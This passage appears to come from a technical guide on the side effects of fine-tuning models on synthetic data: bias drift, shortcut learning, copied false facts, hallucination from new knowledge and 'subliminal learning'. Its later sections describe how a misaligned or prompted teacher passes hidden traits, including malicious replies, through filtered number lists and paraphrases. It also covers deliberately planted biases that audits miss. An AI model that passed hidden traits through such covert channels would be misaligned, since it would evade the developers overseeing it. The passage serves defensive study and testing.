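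Counting men and women in the data would not have predicted the direction of the changes. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, yet training on synthetic biographies raised men's recommended salaries more than women's. The hiring results also changed by culture, although the prompt didn't mention it.

Li and colleagues also used neutral data in a five-round test, mixing equal parts synthetic text and new original biographies in each round. Classification got worse for both sexes, by very roughly 2 or 3 points. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, but by only a few thousand dollars. The share of Arabic candidates kept falling. Drift built up gradually even though half the data in each round was original.

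The direction of the change varied between models. After the researchers replaced half of GPT-4o-mini's 89,600 original training biographies with synthetic ones, it chose women more often and recommended higher salaries for them and lower ones for men. This strengthened its existing preference for women in hiring but narrowed its salary gap, which had favoured men. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's fairness training explains its behaviour. Four Qwen models changed in men's favour, as Llama had, and the larger ones were no less affected than the smaller ones. A DeepSeek model changed in women's favour.

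### Three remedies that each work in places

Li and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these effects. The simplest was to start each synthetic text with a warning that it may contain bias, a form of conditioning like the harm tags described earlier. The warning worked best overall for classifying women's biographies and also helped with salaries, but it did little for hiring unless the synthetic share was only 5%.

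As another remedy, the researchers masked sensitive words, replacing names and cultural labels with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". This had some effect on cultural classification at a 5% share, but it was generally the weakest remedy, because masking leaves other patterns in place and can remove useful context. With GPT-4o-mini, masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates, but a gap between the sexes remained.

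The third remedy changed the training loss. Let φ be the model's embedding of an example. The researchers added a penalty equal to

(average φ over original data − average φ over synthetic data)²

so that the model learned to represent the two kinds of text similarly. This was the best remedy for hiring and salaries, especially at shares of 5% to 20%. It did less where the two kinds of text already had similar embeddings, as with the cultural questions, because the bias there was in the answers. For one kind of cultural prompt, none of the three worked well.

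These remedies can't replace a check of the data. A developer who knows that a prompt produces mostly female dentists can specify the sex at random in the prompt, then measure whether the student model still changes.

### Shortcuts that don't get worse

A model can also do well on ordinary examples by relying on a shortcut. For example, a model that has to decide whether one sentence follows from another might only check whether they share the same words. This often works, but "The nurse called the patient" doesn't follow from "The patient called the nurse". If a model that uses this shortcut writes training data, the data might teach the shortcut even more strongly.

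In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this question with Llama 2 7B. They trained classifiers on between 0 and 391,722 examples from MultiNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, then trained each classifier further on up to 73,080 synthetic examples or the same number of original ones. HANS, a separate test, contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts give the wrong answer.

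Only one of the six starting models clearly showed the expected pattern of higher scores on MultiNLI and lower scores on HANS. Further training on original data usually helped more on HANS, or did less harm, than training on synthetic data, but the difference was smaller than expected. On MultiNLI, enough synthetic data improved the undertrained classifiers about as much as original data did.

Pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first were about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the original. But the second sentence followed from the first in 92% of these pairs, compared with 90% in the original data, so the shortcut was hardly more reliable. This may explain why there was so little harm. When Zhang and Pavlick built a synthetic set in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the hardest part of HANS fell towards zero. Whether synthetic data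 reinforces a shortcut therefore seems to depend on how reliably the shortcut predicts the answer in that data, which a developer can measure before training.

This null result comes from a single task and an old model, and the data was unfiltered. Filtering with a judge that relies on the same shortcut could strengthen the link by removing examples that don't fit it.

### Learning the format too well

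Zhang and Pavlick mention an earlier experiment in which the uniform format of synthetic data made a model worse at following instructions. The experiment continued pretraining a 2-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens, 2% of which were question-answer pairs from GPT-4. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 32.7. After instruction tuning, however, it scored 24.0 on the stricter measure of FollowBench, which tests requests with several constraints, compared with 27.6 for the model without the extra pretraining. A further 300 billion tokens of ordinary text raised the score only to 25.2. The loss is small, but an average over knowledge and mathematics tests would not have shown it.

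A uniform format can sometimes help. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) compares training on crowdsourced answers to product questions with training on answers from Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Models trained on the synthetic answers could be more accurate, even though the synthetic questions were more alike than the human ones. The paper's explanation is that the synthetic answers consistently matched the passages they were based on, while the crowdsourced ones were noisier. Such consistency may benefit a product that always answers in one way from supplied documents, but a uniform format could do more harm to a general-purpose assistant, which has to handle requests for a single word, a table or a letter.

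### False facts passed from teacher to student

In 2023, many developers were training small models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style much better than its accuracy. Human raters liked the models' answers, including some that were completely wrong. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's safer style, which the paper describes as a benefit.

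Imitation does more direct harm if the teacher's facts are wrong. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to advise people who want to study abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weak model by current standards, wrote all 2,274 training conversations. The checks covered format, duplicates and length, but not factual accuracy.

Hosen tested the model on 50 held-out prompts before and after training. The trained model's answers were more similar to Gemini's, an improvement by that measure. But a blinded judge from the Claude family preferred the untrained model's answers on 46% of prompts and the trained model's on 18%. Hosen then checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors by the trained model and none by the untrained one. Refusals don't explain the difference, because both models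 answered nearly every prompt.

All four kinds of error were already in the training data. For example, one training answer stated that international students in Australia may be eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after 12 months. The trained model's answer gave the period as six months. International students are generally not eligible and must have special health cover. The model had learned the false claim without memorising the sentence, so a search for copied text would not have found the source. In a random sample of 40 training answers, 11 contained a clear factual error, and 16 did if less certain cases are counted.

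The study is small, and Hosen checked only prompts on which the judge had scored the models differently, mostly in the untrained model's favour. The four errors therefore can't give an error rate. Hosen also suggests testing whether the trained model gets worse on topics where the training answers were correct. Without that control, the study shows that the bad data was enough to explain the errors, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning itself contributed.

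### True facts the student didn't know

Correct answers in the training data can also cause errors. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that their tendency to state falsehoods increases linearly as they learn them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a control for fine-tuning itself.

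In one experiment, researchers questioned Qwen 2.5 1.5B repeatedly to find facts that it always got right and facts that it never did. They trained one copy on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and another on known facts only. They then tested both on other facts that the model had known before training. The copy trained only on known facts got 95.8% right. The copy that also learned new facts peaked at 93% early in training, then fell to 78.0%. The new facts were true and came from Wikipedia, so the problem isn't specific to synthetic data. But data written by a strong teacher is likely to include facts that a small student doesn't know.

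The new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had code-like names such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model lost almost none of its existing knowledge, even with a million new facts. This counts against the explanation that the model runs out of capacity. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

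Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. One is to freeze most of the model and train only its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to each other. Accuracy on the old facts was then 93.1%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. The other is to save a snapshot of the model after one pass over the known facts, then add a term to the loss,

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(snapshot ‖ student)

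where λ sets how strongly the term holds the student's predictions close to the snapshot's. The student learned the new facts almost as well as before and still got 91% of the old ones right.

Training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which a language model wrote, did much less damage. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the snapshot term, it rose to 85.2% instead, and the answers were slightly better. A developer who tunes on a teacher's answers can therefore easily avoid most of this harm, at least in a model of this size.

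Learning from a teacher can also make a student get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, even when it has the facts it needs. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines such cases. In some reasoning tasks, the student reached the right answer, then began an unnecessary check like those in the teacher's text and changed to a wrong answer. On factual questions, it imitated the teacher's confidence when it should have been unsure. The paper looks only at failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

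### Training on what the model already believes

If unfamiliar facts cause errors, a model's own text might be better training data than an encyclopedia. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten texts about every person, plot or medical term in a list. A filter removed doubtful claims, and another language model combined the rest into training texts.

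One filter kept the claims that matched Wikipedia. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a claim is true. It reflects what the model "believes". The table gives the share of correct claims when the trained models explained medical terms they had not trained on:

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
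| Wikipedia | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepts | 64.1% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Own text, filtered at random | 41.1% | 47.9% | 41.2% |
| Own text, claims that match Wikipedia | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| Own text, claims the probe accepts | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

Synthetic text filtered with the probe did best for all three models, beating the Wikipedia data by 12 to 17 points. Random filtering did much worse, so the benefit came mainly from choosing the right claims rather than from using the model's own text. The probe also improved the Wikipedia data, presumably by removing facts the model didn't know.

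The gains over the untrained models are less impressive than they look. Untrained Mistral made about 66 claims per answer, while the trained versions made about ten and so had fewer chances to be wrong. The comparison with Wikipedia is fairer, because the training texts for every method contained the same number of claims each.

The method makes a model more careful with what it knows but can't fill a gap in its knowledge. The hypothetical developer's assistant already sees plenty of medicine in its exam questions, so its gap is mostly in wording. Answers that rely on facts the student knows should therefore be safer than answers full of the teacher's extra details. A developer can check whether the student knows each fact by asking it before training.

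### A before-and-after test plan

The developer starts with the saved model as it was before instruction tuning, and trains three versions that differ only in 850 examples:

| Version | Added to the 20,000 original pairs |
|---|---|
| Original | 850 of the same pairs, repeated |
| Own answers | The 850 rewritten questions, with answers by the untrained student |
| Teacher's answers | The 850 rewritten questions, with answers by the teacher |

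The difference between the "teacher's answers" and "original" versions shows the whole effect of adding the rewritten pairs, while the difference between "teacher's answers" and "own answers" shows the effect of the teacher's answers alone. The "own answers" version is only for the experiment, because it may give bad medical advice. If the starting model can't yet answer questions in a usable form, the developer can take the answers from the "original" version instead.

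Each version needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, since the result of a single run can be very misleading. The added pairs are only 4% of the data, so their side effects may be too small to see. Training another version on the 850 pairs alone would exaggerate the side effects and show which ones to look for.

All versions then take the same tests:

| What may have changed | Test |
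|---|---|
| Answers to the missing kind of question | Real questions from the logs, graded by clinicians who don't know which version answered |
| Facts the model knew | Questions the starting model got right every time, asked again |
| Social bias | The same symptoms with only the patient's sex or name changed |
| Style | Answer length, the commonest openings, and the number of hedges |
| Following instructions | Requests for unusual formats, such as a one-word answer |
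| Shortcuts | Pairs such as the two rash messages, where a small change alters the right answer |
| Safety | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful |
| Judging, if the model will grade text | Agreement with people on answers from several model families |

The test questions must come from people. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, calls training on synthetic data and testing on real data the field's most trustworthy evaluation method, and notes that few studies do it.

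Similarity to the teacher is also a poor measure of success. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, show this with small simulated networks in which the teacher can't represent part of the true task. As they made that part larger, the student's error on the true task rose, but its distance from the teacher stayed the same. A developer who measures both can tell a poor teacher from a student that is too small to learn, because with a poor teacher the student matches the teacher closely and still gets the task wrong.

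For tests with right and wrong answers, the developer should count the questions whose results change. If b of n questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the net loss is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. For example, if 30 of 500 answers about known facts become wrong and 12 others become right, the net loss is 3.6%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the loss is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of questions. The 30 new mistakes also show what kind of fact the model lost. If 18 of them concern drug doses, that concentration matters more than the average loss.

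The developer should set limits before seeing any results, such as no increase in wrong doses and no more than a 20% rise in answer length. With this many tests, one or two will probably fail by chance, so the developer should repeat a failed test with new questions before acting on it.

If a fault appears only in the version with the teacher's answers, the developer can look for it among the 850 pairs, as Hosen did with the false Medicare claim. The developer can then correct or remove the pairs responsible, retrain, and repeat the test. This works only for faults that a reader can see in the text, and some traits pass from teacher to student without visible signs in it.

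## Traits that pass through faithful rewrites

All 850 of the developer's rewritten questions could pass the checks for meaning and variety and still pass on one of the teacher's habits to the assistant. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data whose content is unrelated to that trait. The first evidence came mostly from lists of numbers, but researchers have since found the same effect in paraphrases.

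### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) telling it that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and threw out any reply that contained anything else. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that these students picked owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Computer code and worked mathematics also carried traits. Number lists from a teacher fine-tuned to behave badly in many ways made students behave badly too, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

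A theorem by the same group suggests why it matters that both models start from the same parameters. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves such a student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this change with Δ is

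η(JΔ)ᵀ(JΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher along Δ, whether the input is about owls or numbers. A student that started elsewhere has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

The argument doesn't show how far the student moves or that the trait will become visible. It also applies to the owl experiment only if a prompt acts like a change in the parameters, because the teacher and student there had identical parameters and only the prompt differed.

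### Paraphrases by a teacher that loves dolphins

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass on a preference through paraphrases that must keep the original meaning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, on topics such as microscopes and software updates. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, had a system prompt to love a certain animal and paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times under strict instructions to preserve the intent. GPT-4o-mini scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal.

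They trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases for ten passes, then asked it to name its favourite animal, using 50 wordings of the question 200 times each. As a control, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt. Both sets of paraphrases went through the same fidelity filter, so any difference between the two copies should come from the teacher's preference rather than from paraphrasing or fine-tuning in general. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with source sentences that disparage the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

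The table gives the rise in preference for the animal, in percentage points, compared with the control:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Disparaging sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

The rise for owls was not statistically significant, while the smaller rises for elephants and wolves were. But these tests measure only variation between questions, and training runs can also differ a great deal. In an experiment with number lists, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found an average owl preference of 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Rises of 2 or 3 points could therefore be chance. The results for dolphins and eagles are more convincing because each appeared with two separate sets of sentences.

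The disparaging sentences hardly affected the control students. After training, they chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, up from 31.8%, and eagles 13.5% of the time, down from 14.0%. Frequent mentions of dolphins therefore don't explain the result. But because the insults didn't make the control students like dolphins less, the experiment doesn't show that a teacher's preference can overcome text that would otherwise change a student's opinion.

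The trait also seems unlikely to have leaked through the paraphrases' meaning. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases. Among the rejects from the disparaging sets, the researchers found seven softened or reversed insults about dolphins and two about eagles. They also looked for telltale words. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases and once in the control's, but in harmless contexts such as a definition of frequency. No one checked the fidelity scores by hand, so a subtler leak remains possible.

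A fidelity filter checks one text at a time, so it can miss a trait that lies in how often the teacher chooses each wording. Suppose a sentence has two equally faithful paraphrases, one with "quickly" and one with "rapidly". A neutral teacher chooses each one 50% of the time, and a teacher with a preference for dolphins chooses "rapidly" 55% of the time. Every paraphrase passes the filter, but the student still learns to choose "rapidly" 55% of the time.

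Egan and colleagues found the effect in another kind of rewriting, summaries of news stories. They used Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student and filtered out references to the preferred animal. A preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

### One direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. They measured one vector in the teacher and one in the student. If h is a model's activation on a training prompt x, the vectors are

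v_teacher = average of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

where "base" is the model before training. The teacher's vector captures what the system prompt does, and the student's captures what training did. During training on number lists, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. In students trained on lists from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed around 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

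Similar directions could be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues added and removed each vector. Adding it tests whether the vector is sufficient for the trait, and removing it tests whether the vector is necessary:

| Vector | When added | When removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Lists from an unprompted teacher gave students the trait | Lists from a prompted teacher gave students almost none of it |
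| Student's | The untrained model named the animal much more often | The trained student lost over half of its preference |

The vector is therefore the main cause of the student's preference for cats, but not the only one. Adding the student's vector to an untrained Qwen model didn't reproduce the full preference, and removing it from the trained student didn't eliminate the preference.

This account explains how training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls. A steering vector that makes a model talk about owls also incidentally affects everything else the model writes, including its choice of digits. Filtering removes the talk of owls but not these other effects. The student can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. The account also closes the gap in the theorem, because adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to changing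 some of the model's parameters.

It also helps predict which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector steered the untrained Qwen model, the more the student came to prefer that animal (correlation 0.75). Four vectors had no effect, and the students didn't acquire those preferences. One of the four was for giraffes, which fits Egan and colleagues' finding that a preference for giraffes failed to pass through summaries with the same model.

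The most relevant test for rewriting used the Alpaca instruction data. Blank and colleagues used a system prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B love tigers, told it to paraphrase the data without changing the meaning, and then filtered out traces of the animal. The student came to prefer tigers, and the tests of both vectors showed the same pattern as with numbers. The test covered only one animal and one model, but its data is much closer to what developers use than a list of numbers is.

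### Where in the text the signal lies

An earlier explanation, from Schrodi and colleagues in 2025, focuses on the data rather than the student. They pointed to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might continue a list with the same twenty numbers, then write 571 and 568 respectively. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these tokens out of the training loss removes most of the transfer.

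The two explanations are compatible, since the student could learn the steering vector mainly from the divergence tokens. For paraphrases, the evidence for the steering vector is more direct than the evidence for divergence tokens. Gisler and colleagues note that the work on divergence tokens used number sequences, and that they didn't test whether its findings extend to their own data.

Other evidence suggests that no small set of tokens is responsible in every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within a list. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect.

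Liu and colleagues measured how much each example contributes. For a prompt p and response r, they define a preference gap,

G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

where the average is over several neutral prompts. Averaged over the responses a teacher writes, G is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the teacher's wording at all. The gap of a single example said little about its effect on the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 between the gap and the change after one training step. But when they trained students on groups of examples with similar gaps, the correlation with the change after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. The trait builds up from many slight nudges. Hosen could trace a false claim about Medicare to particular training answers, but a developer who searched the 850 pairs for the source of a subliminal trait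 might find nothing wrong with any of them.

### How far the results apply to ordinary rewriting

Most of the traits tested are harmless, and the tests for them are crude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student that names owls might have acquired a preference for them, or the idea of owls might only come up more readily. Blank and colleagues report that students of a cat-loving teacher never name cats as their least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference.

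Traits that matter more, such as misalignment, can also pass through number lists. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on lists from a misaligned teacher, and 29.5% of its replies to test questions were malicious, compared with none before training. With Llama, the share was only 0.6%. Style can pass through too. Blank and colleagues trained one student model on number lists from a teacher with a system prompt to love haiku, and the student answered a question about rivers with a haiku.

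Even a skill can pass from teacher to student this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that counted the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's ordinary answers to unrelated Alpaca instructions. It stayed far below the teacher's accuracy, while a control student remained at the original 26.6%.

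The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at a medium rank and vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest with the smallest add-ons. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists,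 the student with all its parameters trained also acquired a strong preference for cats, so the effect isn't an artefact of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues also found that new examples matter more than repeated ones. Forty passes over 10,000 lists gave a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800, except with the smallest add-ons. Gisler and colleagues had 10,000 different paraphrases but only 1,000 source sentences, and they suggest that more sources might have produced a larger effect. Their ten passes, however, may have increased the effect, since the students' preferences in Feng and colleagues' experiments kept rising slowly with repetition.

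The hypothetical developer uses far less teacher-written text than any of these experiments did. The 850 pairs are 4% of the training set, whereas Gisler and colleagues' students trained only on the teacher's paraphrases. The risk is probably lower for the developer, though these experiments don't show by how much. A real teacher may also have weaker traits than one prompted to think about an animal all the time. When Blank and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of a prompt to give the teacher a preference for cats, the student named cats 19.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% when the teacher was prompted.

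Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the trait is tied to its context, has held up better. A Qwen student trained with its usual system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time under that prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt. This offers little protection in practice, because developers usually train a model in the format users will see. But a test with a different system prompt could miss the trait.

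### Teachers from other model families

Transfer is much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. Liu and colleagues had three models write number lists under a prompt to love owls, then trained each model on lists from all three. To favour transfer, each student trained on the quarter of the lists with the largest preference gaps by its own probabilities. These are the shares of answers that named owls:

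| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Qwen and Llama named owls about 1% of the time without this training, so lists from another family had almost no effect on them. Blank and colleagues found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Even other sizes of Qwen2.5 changed by no more than 4 points after training on lists from the 7-billion-parameter model, while a student of the same size gained 66 points. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

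Traits can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. With number lists, Tang and colleagues found some transfer for every kind of difference they tested between teacher and student, including between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. A student counted as successful if it preferred the teacher's favourite animal more than every control student did. Among Pythia models of the same size, 97% of students succeeded when the teacher was the same model, but only 19% did when the teacher had different starting parameters and had seen its pretraining data in a different order. The typical gain among successful students fell from 35.3 points to 0.8, though the largest was 61.1. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language.

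In 2026, Draganov and colleagues showed that preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. They used answers to Alpaca instructions and filtered out references to the teacher's favourite subject. But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that found faint traces of the preference in the filtered answers, often clear enough for people or language-model judges to spot. The preference may therefore have passed through the meaning of the text, which a better filter could catch. Gisler and colleagues used stricter paraphrases, which might settle the question, but they tested only one model.

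Pretraining on rewritten web pages is probably less exposed to this problem than instruction tuning, because a student that starts from random parameters doesn't share a starting point with its teacher. Tang and colleagues found that early checkpoints of a model acquired preferences from number lists only weakly. The riskiest common practice is to have one version of an assistant write instruction data for the next when both come from the same pretrained model.

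### What a developer can do

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher, because a trait may be obvious in its answers even if it is invisible in its paraphrases. The developer should run the tests with the system prompt the teacher uses for rewriting, since the trait came from that prompt in most of these experiments. A cheerful persona or a company's house style in the prompt could pass to the student in the same way, so a plain prompt is safer.

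A test that finds no unwanted trait doesn't guarantee clean data, because developers can only test for traits they think of. The strength of a trait in the teacher also only imperfectly predicts how much of it the student will acquire. Tang and colleagues made teachers prefer bears by training them on documents that stated this preference. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about equally biased but greatly reduced how much of the preference students acquired. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than from text it had written.

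Using a teacher from a different model family gives the best protection for the least effort. If the assistant is built on a Qwen model, the developer can have a Gemma or Llama model do the rewriting. Students can still learn visible social bias or false facts from any teacher.

The developer's records for each rewrite should also include the teacher's system prompt and the pretrained model the teacher came from, because nobody can identify the affected rewrites by reading them. These records also help against anyone who plants a bias on purpose. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an audit that detected and repaired one class of hidden trait almost perfectly in its tests. It found no such remedy for behaviours that appear only under certain conditions, and relies on provenance records and governance for those.

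Several methods reduce transfer during training, but most require the developer to know the trait. Liu and colleagues add a penalty when the student moves too far along a known trait's direction. This lowered owl preference in Qwen from 30.7% to 1.7% and malicious replies from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. With Llama, accuracy fell by about 4 points. General penalties that hold a student close to its starting point are not a safe substitute. Feng and colleagues found that penalising parameter changes strengthened transfer, probably because such penalties favour simple changes and a preference for an animal is one. A KL penalty, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used to protect known facts, could reduce malicious replies in Liu and colleagues' tests, but accuracy fell by about 12 points when it matched the reduction from their own method.

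Egan and colleagues' method can find a trait that nobody has named. It trains the same base model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher, such as number lists, code and summaries, and records the change in parameters Δ_j each time. The skills needed differ between tasks, but the trait should appear in every change to much the same degree. The method therefore looks for the direction that is most consistent across tasks,

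û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is a matrix of how the changes vary between tasks. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks directions on which the tasks disagree. Subtracting the component along û from a student's update removed its preference for an animal without harming its performance on the task. Pushing the model a long way along û made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which shows a developer what the trait is.

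The method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model, with the same system prompt for every task. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher, which is a lot of work for checking 850 questions.

An option that takes fewer resources is to add one more version of the assistant to the earlier test plan, trained on the same 850 questions rewritten and answered by a teacher from another family. Differences between the two teachers' students would suggest that the teacher had an effect, even if nobody can find its source in the text. The comparison should include open requests such as "Tell me a short story", because direct questions can miss a trait. In Feng and colleagues' work, many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal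 but mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.
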